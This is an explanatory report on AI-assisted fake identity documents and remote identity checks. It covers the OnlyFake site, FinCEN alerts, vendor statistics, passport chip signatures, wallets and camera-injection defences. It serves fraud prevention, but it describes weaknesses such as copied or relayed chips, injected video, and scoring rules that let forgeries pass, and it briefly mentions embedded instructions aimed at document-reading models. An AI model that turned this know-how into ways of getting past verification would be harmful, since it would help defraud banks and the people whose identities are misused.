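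In 2024, 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* drew wide attention to a site that sold fake IDs for $15. The journalists ordered a California driver's licence with invented details and found it highly convincing. They then used a second fake ID to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

That is the only pass that anyone outside the business has documented, and it was a single attempt. Coinspeaker's *AI-Generated IDs for $15 Threaten Crypto Exchange KYC Standards* repeats customers' claims in a Telegram channel that OnlyFake passports had also worked at the exchanges Kraken, Bybit, Bitget and Huobi and at PayPal. Unchained reported that the owner made similar claims about Binance, Kraken and Coinbase. Customer reports in a seller's channel are poor evidence because people whose documents failed may have complained elsewhere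 or not at all. The seller's own claims are even weaker evidence. OKX denied any involvement in fraud or endorsement of it.

OnlyFake went offline after 404 Media's report but was evidently back by May 2024, when the FBI began making undercover purchases from it. The agents received fake US passports, driver's licences and a Social Security card. The May 2024 date comes from *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article summarizing a later interview with the site's operator.

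The operator was Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025, and on 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carried a maximum sentence of 15 years. In June the court sentenced him to the 12 months he had already spent in custody, Antipov writes. Immigration authorities held him for two more months, and the United States deported him in August. He had converted his earnings through an exchange account in his own name.

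Nazarenko also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, which prosecutors describe as the site's proceeds. At $15 each, the official minimum of 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000. At that price, $1.2 million corresponds to 80,000 documents, or more if many customers received bulk discounts. A rise in the value of cryptocurrency could account for part of the difference, but the true number of documents may well be several times the official minimum.

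The site's own figure, that its "generators" could create up to 20,000 documents a day, is much less believable as a measure of sales. Selling that many at $15 each would have earned it $1.2 million in four days. The software may have been able to produce that many, but the site can't have sold anything close to it.

### What the operator said about AI

How much AI OnlyFake used is also in dispute. In 2024 the site advertised "neural networks", and many news reports repeated the term. The prosecutors' account of the guilty plea does not mention AI. In November 2026, Nazarenko gave his own version to the journalist who had first exposed the site. Cox (2026) writes in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that he started by hand, then automated the work, and added generative AI only after it became widespread. Antipov adds that the AI produced faces and backgrounds.

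If that is right, the name and dates on an OnlyFake document did not come from an image generator. An extraction model would then have had clean text to read, without the malformed letters that often appear in AI-made cards. This fits Vinogradov's suspicion that forgery services use generators only for supporting tasks. The account comes mainly from the recollection of a man convicted of fraud, though he has no obvious reason to play down the technology he once advertised.

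People were buying forged identity documents for online checks long before image generators were any good, though AI may have made such documents cheaper or more varied. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that a business called SecondEye had sold digital versions of false identity documents since at least 2011, for opening accounts at banks, payment firms and social media sites. Prosecutors in Montana have charged a man from Bangladesh with running marketplaces for digital templates of passports and licences (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana, *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses*).

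In February 2024, a group of United Nations experts wrote to Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers were using OnlyFake documents to register on freelance, social media and payment sites so that they could get jobs under false names. He refused to give the experts the information they asked for. In the interview with Cox, he admitted that he used to justify the sales by telling himself that the buyers were responsible for what they did with the documents. He said the project had grown faster than his understanding of its consequences.

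### Warnings from the US Treasury

Banks know more than journalists about which forgeries passed identity checks, but they rarely publish it. US financial firms must, however, report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In an alert of 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) said that reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since the start of 2023, and that the schemes often involved altered or invented identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with documents that banks suspected were made with AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

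Banks often discovered these documents when they reviewed a customer's account-opening papers a second time. In other cases, they looked again because of suspicious account activity, such as money being moved out as soon as it arrived. The first check had therefore passed at least some documents that reviewers later questioned. Reviewers at that stage can use more evidence than the picture of the card. A reverse image search may find the portrait in an online gallery of AI-generated faces, and the birth date may not fit the apparent age of the person in the photograph. Comparing the birth date with the photograph requires reading the date correctly, so accurate extraction can help expose a forgery.

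The alert is better evidence than an advertisement on Telegram, since it draws on reports from many institutions that are legally required to file them. But banks file these reports when they suspect something, and FinCEN also describes the AI-made documents as suspected. The alert doesn't give the number of forged documents or the total number of checks. Greater awareness could also explain part of the increase, because employees who have just read about deepfakes will report more of them.

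In an alert, FinCEN asked firms to add a key term to future reports about deepfake fraud, which makes those reports easier to find and count. It does not seem to have replaced the alert, and a release about relationship investment scams still refers institutions to it (FinCEN, 2026).

### Industry statistics

Companies that sell identity checks publish far more numbers than governments do. *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (CyberSec24, November 2026) reported a 165% rise in deepfake detections over the previous year. CyberSec24 took the figure from the news site Help Net Security, which took it from a report by Entrust, a company that sells identity verification. The figure is therefore based on deepfakes that a vendor detected. The methods in the report include prepared videos sent to the service through a virtual camera and replays of stolen genuine photos or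 videos. It is unclear how many of the detections involved a forged document.

A rise in detections can come from more attacks, from better detection or from more customers to check:

detections = number of checks × share that are attacks × share of attacks detected

A 165% rise means 2.65 times as many detections. If the number of checks stayed the same and Entrust's software improved from catching 40% of deepfakes to catching 80%, the number of attacks rose by only about a third, since 2 × 1.325 = 2.65. The software may not have improved nearly that much, but the headline figure doesn't rule that out.

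Another widely repeated claim is that digital forgeries made up 57.46% of detected document fraud in 2024, up from 16.7% the year before. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* cites it to show how fast the threat is growing, and adds that 40.8% of attempts targeted national identity cards. The paper attributes the numbers only to "identity-verification data". They appear to come from an earlier edition of Entrust's annual fraud report. If so, they too cover only the fraud that one company's systems caught among its own clients' applicants.

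Better detection alone could produce a jump of that size. Imagine a vendor that receives 1,000 digital and 1,000 physical forgeries in each of two years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical forgeries detected | 600 | 600 |
| Digital forgeries detected | 120 | 810 |
| Digital share of detected fraud | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| Forgeries missed | 1,280 | 590 |

The attacks did not change in this example. The digital share more than tripled because the vendor learned to recognize digital forgeries, which made its customers safer. The same percentages could also result from a real increase in digital forgeries or a fall in physical ones. "Digital" presumably includes edits made in ordinary image software, so even a real increase may have little to do with AI.

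A bank would rather know how many forgeries get through:

miss rate = undetected forgeries / (detected forgeries + undetected forgeries)

The published share counts only detected forgeries, in both the numerator and the denominator. A vendor that misses 1% of forgeries and one that misses 90% can therefore report the same 57.46%. The vendor can't add the number of forgeries it missed, because it doesn't know which of the documents it approved were forged. DHS can calculate a miss rate only because it supplies the forged documents itself.

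Vendors' fraud counts are harder to trust because vendors gain from alarming numbers and have little reason to publish estimates of what their products miss. The counts may still be accurate, and because vendors process many more real applications than any researcher, a sudden change in their data may be the first sign of a new attack. The counts are more useful for learning what kinds of attack exist than for estimating how common or successful they are.

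Counts of forged documents also leave out some fraud. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) cites research by the vendor Socure suggesting that offenders are exploiting genuine identities to evade traditional checks. If the document is also genuine, even a perfect forgery detector would not flag it.

### Which part of the check failed

An identity check can fail because the software misreads the document, nothing detects the forgery, the face comparison accepts the wrong person, or the firm's policy allows doubtful cases to pass. For most of the incidents above, the public evidence does not show which of these happened.

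| Case | What is known | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|
| DHS document tests | Five of seven systems accepted too many forgeries | Authentication |
| DHS selfie tests | Some systems could not crop the portrait properly | Portrait extraction, before face comparison |
| The OKX experiment | One forged ID passed | Authentication missed it or policy did not require it |
| Accounts in FinCEN's alert | Banks suspected the documents on a later review | Not stated |
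| North Korean IT workers | UN experts said they registered with OnlyFake documents | Not stated |
| Virtual cameras in Entrust's report | Prepared video replaced the live camera | Capture or face check, if the attack succeeded |

The OKX experiment shows how little an outsider can learn from a successful attempt. The exchange may have run an authenticity check that gave the wrong result, set the threshold too low, or not run an authenticity check on that document. Antipov reports that, according to former employees, OKX tightened its checks afterwards. That could mean a stricter threshold, an additional step or a different supplier, so it doesn't show why the attempt succeeded.

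The software presumably read the forged documents correctly in most of these cases, since an applicant whose card it can't read will usually have to try again before opening an account. None of the reports mentions an attack that causes a misreading, such as an adversarial perturbation or an embedded instruction.

High extraction confidence could still have helped forged cards pass if a firm's policy relied on it. A firm might approve every card whose fields score above a threshold, or skip a slower authenticity check when the scores are high. The rule would then be at fault, even if the scores were accurate. This may well happen at firms that use straight-through processing, but no public account of a real incident seems to document it.

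To establish how a forged document passed an identity check, an investigator would need the model's confidence score for each field, the result of any authenticity check, and the rule that combined them. Firms may keep these records, but they have good reasons not to publish them, including the risk of revealing the threshold to forgers. Banks can use FinCEN's key term to mark a report as a case of deepfake fraud, but the term doesn't record which of the bank's checks the document passed.

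## Evidence of authenticity that does not depend on the picture

A forger can imitate everything on a passport that a camera can capture. The digital signature on the passport's chip is much harder to imitate, because only the issuing country has the secret key that produces it. Official records, digital wallets and controls on the camera can provide further evidence. Each check establishes something different, and none works for every applicant or against every kind of fraud.

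### How a passport chip proves its data

The chip in an electronic passport holds several files, called data groups. One contains the text of the machine-readable zone (MRZ), and another contains the portrait. The issuer signs this data with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* and ICAO describe the procedure:

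1. When it makes the passport, the issuer calculates a hash of each data group. A hash is a short code that changes unpredictably if any character in the file changes.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes and stores the list and the signature on the chip.
3. Later, a phone or other reader copies the data groups, calculates their hashes again and compares them with the signed list.
4. The reader checks the signature on the list, using the public key in the issuer's certificate.
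5. The reader checks that the country's top-level signing authority signed that certificate. It needs the authority's own certificate from a source it trusts.

If a forger changes the year of birth in the chip's data from 2009 to 1999, the hash no longer matches the list, so step 3 fails. If the forger also replaces the hash in the list, step 4 fails because the signature belongs to the old list. If the forger signs the new list with a different key, step 5 fails because no country has vouched for that key.

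The check digits in the MRZ offer much weaker protection:

| | MRZ check digit | Chip signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who can produce a valid one | Anyone who knows the public rule | Only someone with the issuer's private key |
| Effect of changing one character | The check may still pass | The check fails |
| What a pass shows | The software probably read the line correctly | The issuing country signed this data |

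The signature covers only the data on the chip. If a forger changes the printed year and leaves the chip alone, all five steps succeed, because the chip still contains 2009. The service must therefore take the birth date from the chip, or at least compare the chip's date with the printed one. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, recommends chip reading as the main way to extract data wherever possible. It warns that OCR can record wrong data and that attackers can exploit it. Data from the chip doesn't pass through a model that reads the picture, so adversarial perturbations and embedded instructions in the picture can't change it.

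A phone usually needs the document number, birth date and expiry date from the MRZ to open the chip, so misreading any of them can prevent the check from starting.

The evidence that digital signature checks work is mathematical, so they have no measured error rate as forgery detectors do. They depend on issuers protecting their private keys and on readers having the right certificates.

### What a valid signature leaves open

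Anyone who can read the data on a chip can copy it, including the signature. Regula's *Security Mechanisms for Electronic Documents*, documentation from a company that sells document readers, warns that the signature check detects changed data but not a complete copy of the chip. ReadID's *Authenticity of ePassports*, also from a vendor, adds that the check doesn't ensure the sender currently has the original passport.

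Some chips let a reader check that they are not copies. Each holds its own private key, which never leaves the chip. The reader sends a fresh random number, and the chip must use the key on it. A copy lacks the key and fails. But Privacy by Design notes that the signature on the data is the only chip security feature ICAO makes mandatory, so a service can't assume a chip has this one.

A relay attack gets around the test for copied chips by passing messages between the reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. Das and colleagues list this as a weakness that chip checks have even when the chip is authentic.

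A stolen passport also passes all of these tests. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) treats forged evidence and genuine evidence used by an impostor as separate threats in its identity-proofing standard. It also requires services to check that a document has not been revoked or reported lost or stolen. NIST accepts electronic passports as evidence but requires another method of linking them to the applicant, such as face comparison.

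The chip makes that comparison more reliable because it supplies a signed portrait that a forger can't replace. Using this portrait should also avoid the portrait-extraction errors that were common in the first DHS face comparison test. The chip does not help if the passport office accepted a morphed photograph, because the country will have signed the morphed image.

Many applicants can't provide a chip reading. US driver's licences generally have no such chip. Some phones lack the short-range radio needed to read one, and services that run in a web browser usually can't use that radio. In 2020, more than two-thirds of countries issued electronic passports, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*. ANSSI and BSI also report that some countries restrict chip reading by law.

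A service may be able to read a chip but not verify it. It needs certificates from every country whose documents it accepts, and those certificates can expire, as Biometric Update explains. Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* notes that countries don't distribute all of them through ICAO's shared directory. If a certificate is missing, the document remains unverified. The service should record that result separately from a signature that fails against the right certificate, which is strong evidence that something is wrong.

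### Asking the issuer

A service can also compare the details on a document with official records. NIST's example for US driver's licences is the Driver's License Data Verification service, through which the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators provides access to issuers' data. NIST also accepts credible sources, which hold data that can be traced to an issuer or that they have compared across several sources.

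A match shows only that a record with these details exists, so a forger who copies a real person's details can still pass this check. NIST allows services to compare the applicant with a portrait held by the issuer, which would expose a forged card that has real details and a new photograph.

These queries need accurate extraction. Suppose a model reads each of five fields correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It reads all five correctly in 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of cases, so about 485 of 9,900 honest applicants would fail an exact match because of a misreading. If a mismatched field has a low extraction confidence score, the service can ask for a better photograph before it suspects fraud.

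Records can be out of date, for example after someone moves or changes their name. NIST lets specially trained staff use additional documents to resolve partial mismatches. It also requires services to stop failed applicants from working out which details matched, since criminals could use that information to correct stolen data.

ETSI notes that some countries require a check against the national population register, while others have no such register. There seem to be no public figures on how many forged documents these checks stop.

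### Mobile licences and digital wallets

A mobile driving licence is a signed digital version of a licence, and a digital identity wallet is an app that can hold several such credentials. In a typical design, the phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected hardware. The issuer signs the holder's details together with the phone's public key. When a service asks for proof, the holder unlocks the credential with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the phone signs a fresh random number.

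The service then checks the issuer's signature on the details and the phone's signature on the random number. Copied data is useless without the phone's private key. NIST accepts this kind of unlocking on the phone as proof that the applicant controls the credential, so a separate face comparison isn't always necessary. But a relative who knows the PIN may be able to unlock the credential too.

A wallet's reliability also depends on the identity check that precedes it. If an issuer fills a wallet from a photograph of a forged card, the issuer signs the false details, and every later signature check succeeds. ANSSI and BSI raise a similar concern about OCR errors in the data used to fill the European Digital Identity Wallet. They write that setting up this wallet must meet the highest of the EU's three assurance levels, and that countries should always consider using their existing electronic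 identity systems to do so.

EU law gave member states until about the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *ETSI defines EUDI Wallet ecosystem’s trust infrastructure with standards rollout* reported on a batch of technical standards for the wallet. In the United States, NIST added wallets to the latest revision of its guidelines. Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reports that Congress and the Treasury are also advancing cryptographic identity.

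These are mostly plans and standards, and actual use is harder to establish. ANSSI and BSI wrote in July 2025 that most remote systems still relied on OCR to extract data from documents. There seems to be no newer public count of how many identity checks use a chip or wallet instead.

### Controls on the camera and the file

Besides the checks for virtual cameras and emulators described earlier, NIST recommends that services defend against injection attacks by authenticating the camera sensor or using device attestation, in which the phone's hardware or operating system provides evidence of the device's state. NIST also requires services to test their image analysis on known forgeries and genuine media, and to give client organizations the error rates on request.

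A successful check is evidence that a real camera took the picture during this session, but not that the card was genuine. The protection also rarely extends to the camera itself. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported in July 2026 that cameras could sign their output in firmware, but that experts thought this was unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many consumer cameras lack this protection.

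Laboratory results for injection detection are good, but they concern faces. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that a product from the biometrics company Idemia Public Security stopped every attack in one laboratory's test. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports no successful attacks in 40 days of independent testing and a false rejection rate of 1.3%.

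A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty. If a laboratory makes n independent attacks and none succeeds, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3/n. After 300 attacks, that is about 1%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker who finds a new method may succeed repeatedly.

Provenance metadata, which is attached to an image file, records which device or program made the image and any later edits. In the Content Credentials standard, the camera or software signs this record, so tampering with it is detectable. But resizing an image, sending it through a messaging app or taking a screenshot can remove the record. Many honest uploads will therefore have none, and a forger can remove a record that identifies an image as AI-generated.

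Even an intact provenance record shows only where the file came from. A phone can produce a correctly signed photograph of a forged card, so provenance is more useful against edited files than against printed forgeries. No published test seems to measure how much it helps with identity documents.

### What the rules require in late 2026

NIST wrote its guidelines for US federal services, though private firms can also follow them. It grades identity documents as fair, strong or superior. At the middle of three assurance levels, an applicant needs one superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair. A superior document contains data digitally signed by the issuer, and the service must verify the signature and its certificate chain. If it can't, the document counts only as strong, and the applicant needs a second document. A verified signature can also replace a comparison with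 official records.

In Europe, ETSI's standard requires an accredited laboratory to test a service's defences against biometric presentation and injection attacks every two years. The first test is due before the end of 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that this deadline affects qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognized certificates for electronic signatures and similar uses.

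These rules already treat a chip as better evidence than a picture. An earlier version of the standard, which ETSI (2022) summarized in a presentation, allowed full automation with a digital identity document but required manual review of a scanned one. According to Inverid, someone who applies for a qualified certificate without an employee's help must now use a document's chip. Inverid sells chip-reading software, so it benefits from that requirement.

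*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's standard the legal reference for these providers from 19 August 2027. It also requires an accredited laboratory or national authority to test their measures for validating physical documents by that date and every two years after that.

The new requirement addresses a gap, but it may be hard to apply consistently. ANSSI and BSI found in July 2025 that there was no standard for testing document checks in remote identity proofing. Without a common method, one laboratory could pass a product that another would fail. The agencies also asked member states to ensure that assessors could legally carry out enough tests, which presumably includes handling forged documents.

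The standards for injection attacks don't fill this gap. The current European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers biometric data. According to the Swedish Institute for Standards (SIS), it excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, has nearly the same scope and was still a working draft in mid-2026. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update post sponsored by a testing laboratory, gives 2027 as the international standard's planned publication date. A product that meets either standard could still accept an injected picture of a forged passport.

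### Three scores instead of one

When a service combines its evidence into a single score, clear print can offset signs of forgery. The invented scores below show how this happens with a simple average.

| Applicant | Reading quality | Document authenticity | Holder match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant, clear photograph | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Forged card with the applicant's own portrait | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
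| Borrowed passport | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Honest applicant, blurred photograph | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The forged card has a higher average than the blurred genuine one. If the service approves everything above 0.765, it accepts the forgery and rejects the honest applicant.

The service should instead set a separate minimum for each score and approve an application only if it meets all three:

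reading ≥ a, authenticity ≥ b and holder match ≥ c

If each score must be at least 0.75, only the first applicant passes. The next step depends on which score is low. The blurred card needs a new photograph, the forged card needs a document examination, and the borrowed passport needs a closer check of the person. ANSSI and BSI similarly set separate goals for a live face, an authentic document and a match between them.

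Some results should not be converted to numerical scores. A chip signature can be valid, invalid or unchecked, and recording "unchecked" as 0.5 would suggest evidence that doesn't exist. The customer record should keep these results next to the name and birth date, so that an employee can later see whether those details came from a verified chip or only from a legible picture.

### When two checks are better than one

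Suppose a service uses two authenticity checks, A and B, and rejects a document if either of them flags it. Each check misses 20% of forgeries. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

| Share of A's missed forgeries that B also misses | Forgeries that pass both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% (the same forgeries defeat both) | 20 |

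In the last row, the second check catches no forgeries that the first one misses. This could easily happen with two image-based detectors that look for similar traces, because a smooth edit or heavy compression may defeat both. A database query relies on different evidence, so its errors should overlap less with a detector's. But a skilled forger may prepare for both checks by putting a real person's details on a well-made card. A firm has to measure the overlap by running both checks on the same set of forgeries, because it can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

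A second check can also turn away more honest people. If each check rejects 5% of genuine documents, together they reject 5% if they make the same mistakes, 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors never overlap.

### People without chips, and the cost to privacy

If chip reading is optional, it may hardly reduce fraud, because forgers will send a picture instead. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with forged documents, and 70% of the honest applicants can use a chip. The other 2,970 honest applicants and all 100 forgers send pictures. If the picture check misses 20% of forgeries, 20 still get through, as many as before the firm introduced chip reading.

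The firm can now concentrate its reviewers on the picture route, where forgeries make up 3.3% of applications, compared with 1% overall. But people whose documents or phones don't support chip reading then face more delay and suspicion. Requiring a chip would close the picture route to forgers, but would also exclude all 2,970 honest applicants who depend on that route.

NIST tries to avoid both problems by telling services to offer several ways to prove identity, while requiring each to provide comparable assurance overall. It also says services should offer trained staff, called trusted referees, to people who can't complete the usual process, such as people with disabilities, older people, people experiencing homelessness and those who can't obtain the required documents. Someone who has already proved their identity may also vouch for an applicant. At the middle level, a code mailed to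 an address confirmed with an authoritative source can tie a document to its holder without a face comparison, though a family member could intercept it. These routes take more time and staff than an automated check.

Stronger evidence can also expose more personal data. Chip reading gives the service a high-quality portrait, a database query may reveal to the issuer where someone is opening an account, and device checks collect information about the phone. NIST allows services to process personal data only as needed for identity proofing, fraud prevention and decisions about access. It also requires a privacy risk assessment and explicit consent for biometrics. ETSI notes that some countries can require the service to keep a copy of the identity document, while others can prohibit it.

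Wallets could reduce some of this exposure. A well-designed wallet can prove that a customer is over 18 without revealing their birth date or a picture of the whole card. A bank that has to identify its customers would benefit less than a website that only checks age, because the bank still needs names and other details.
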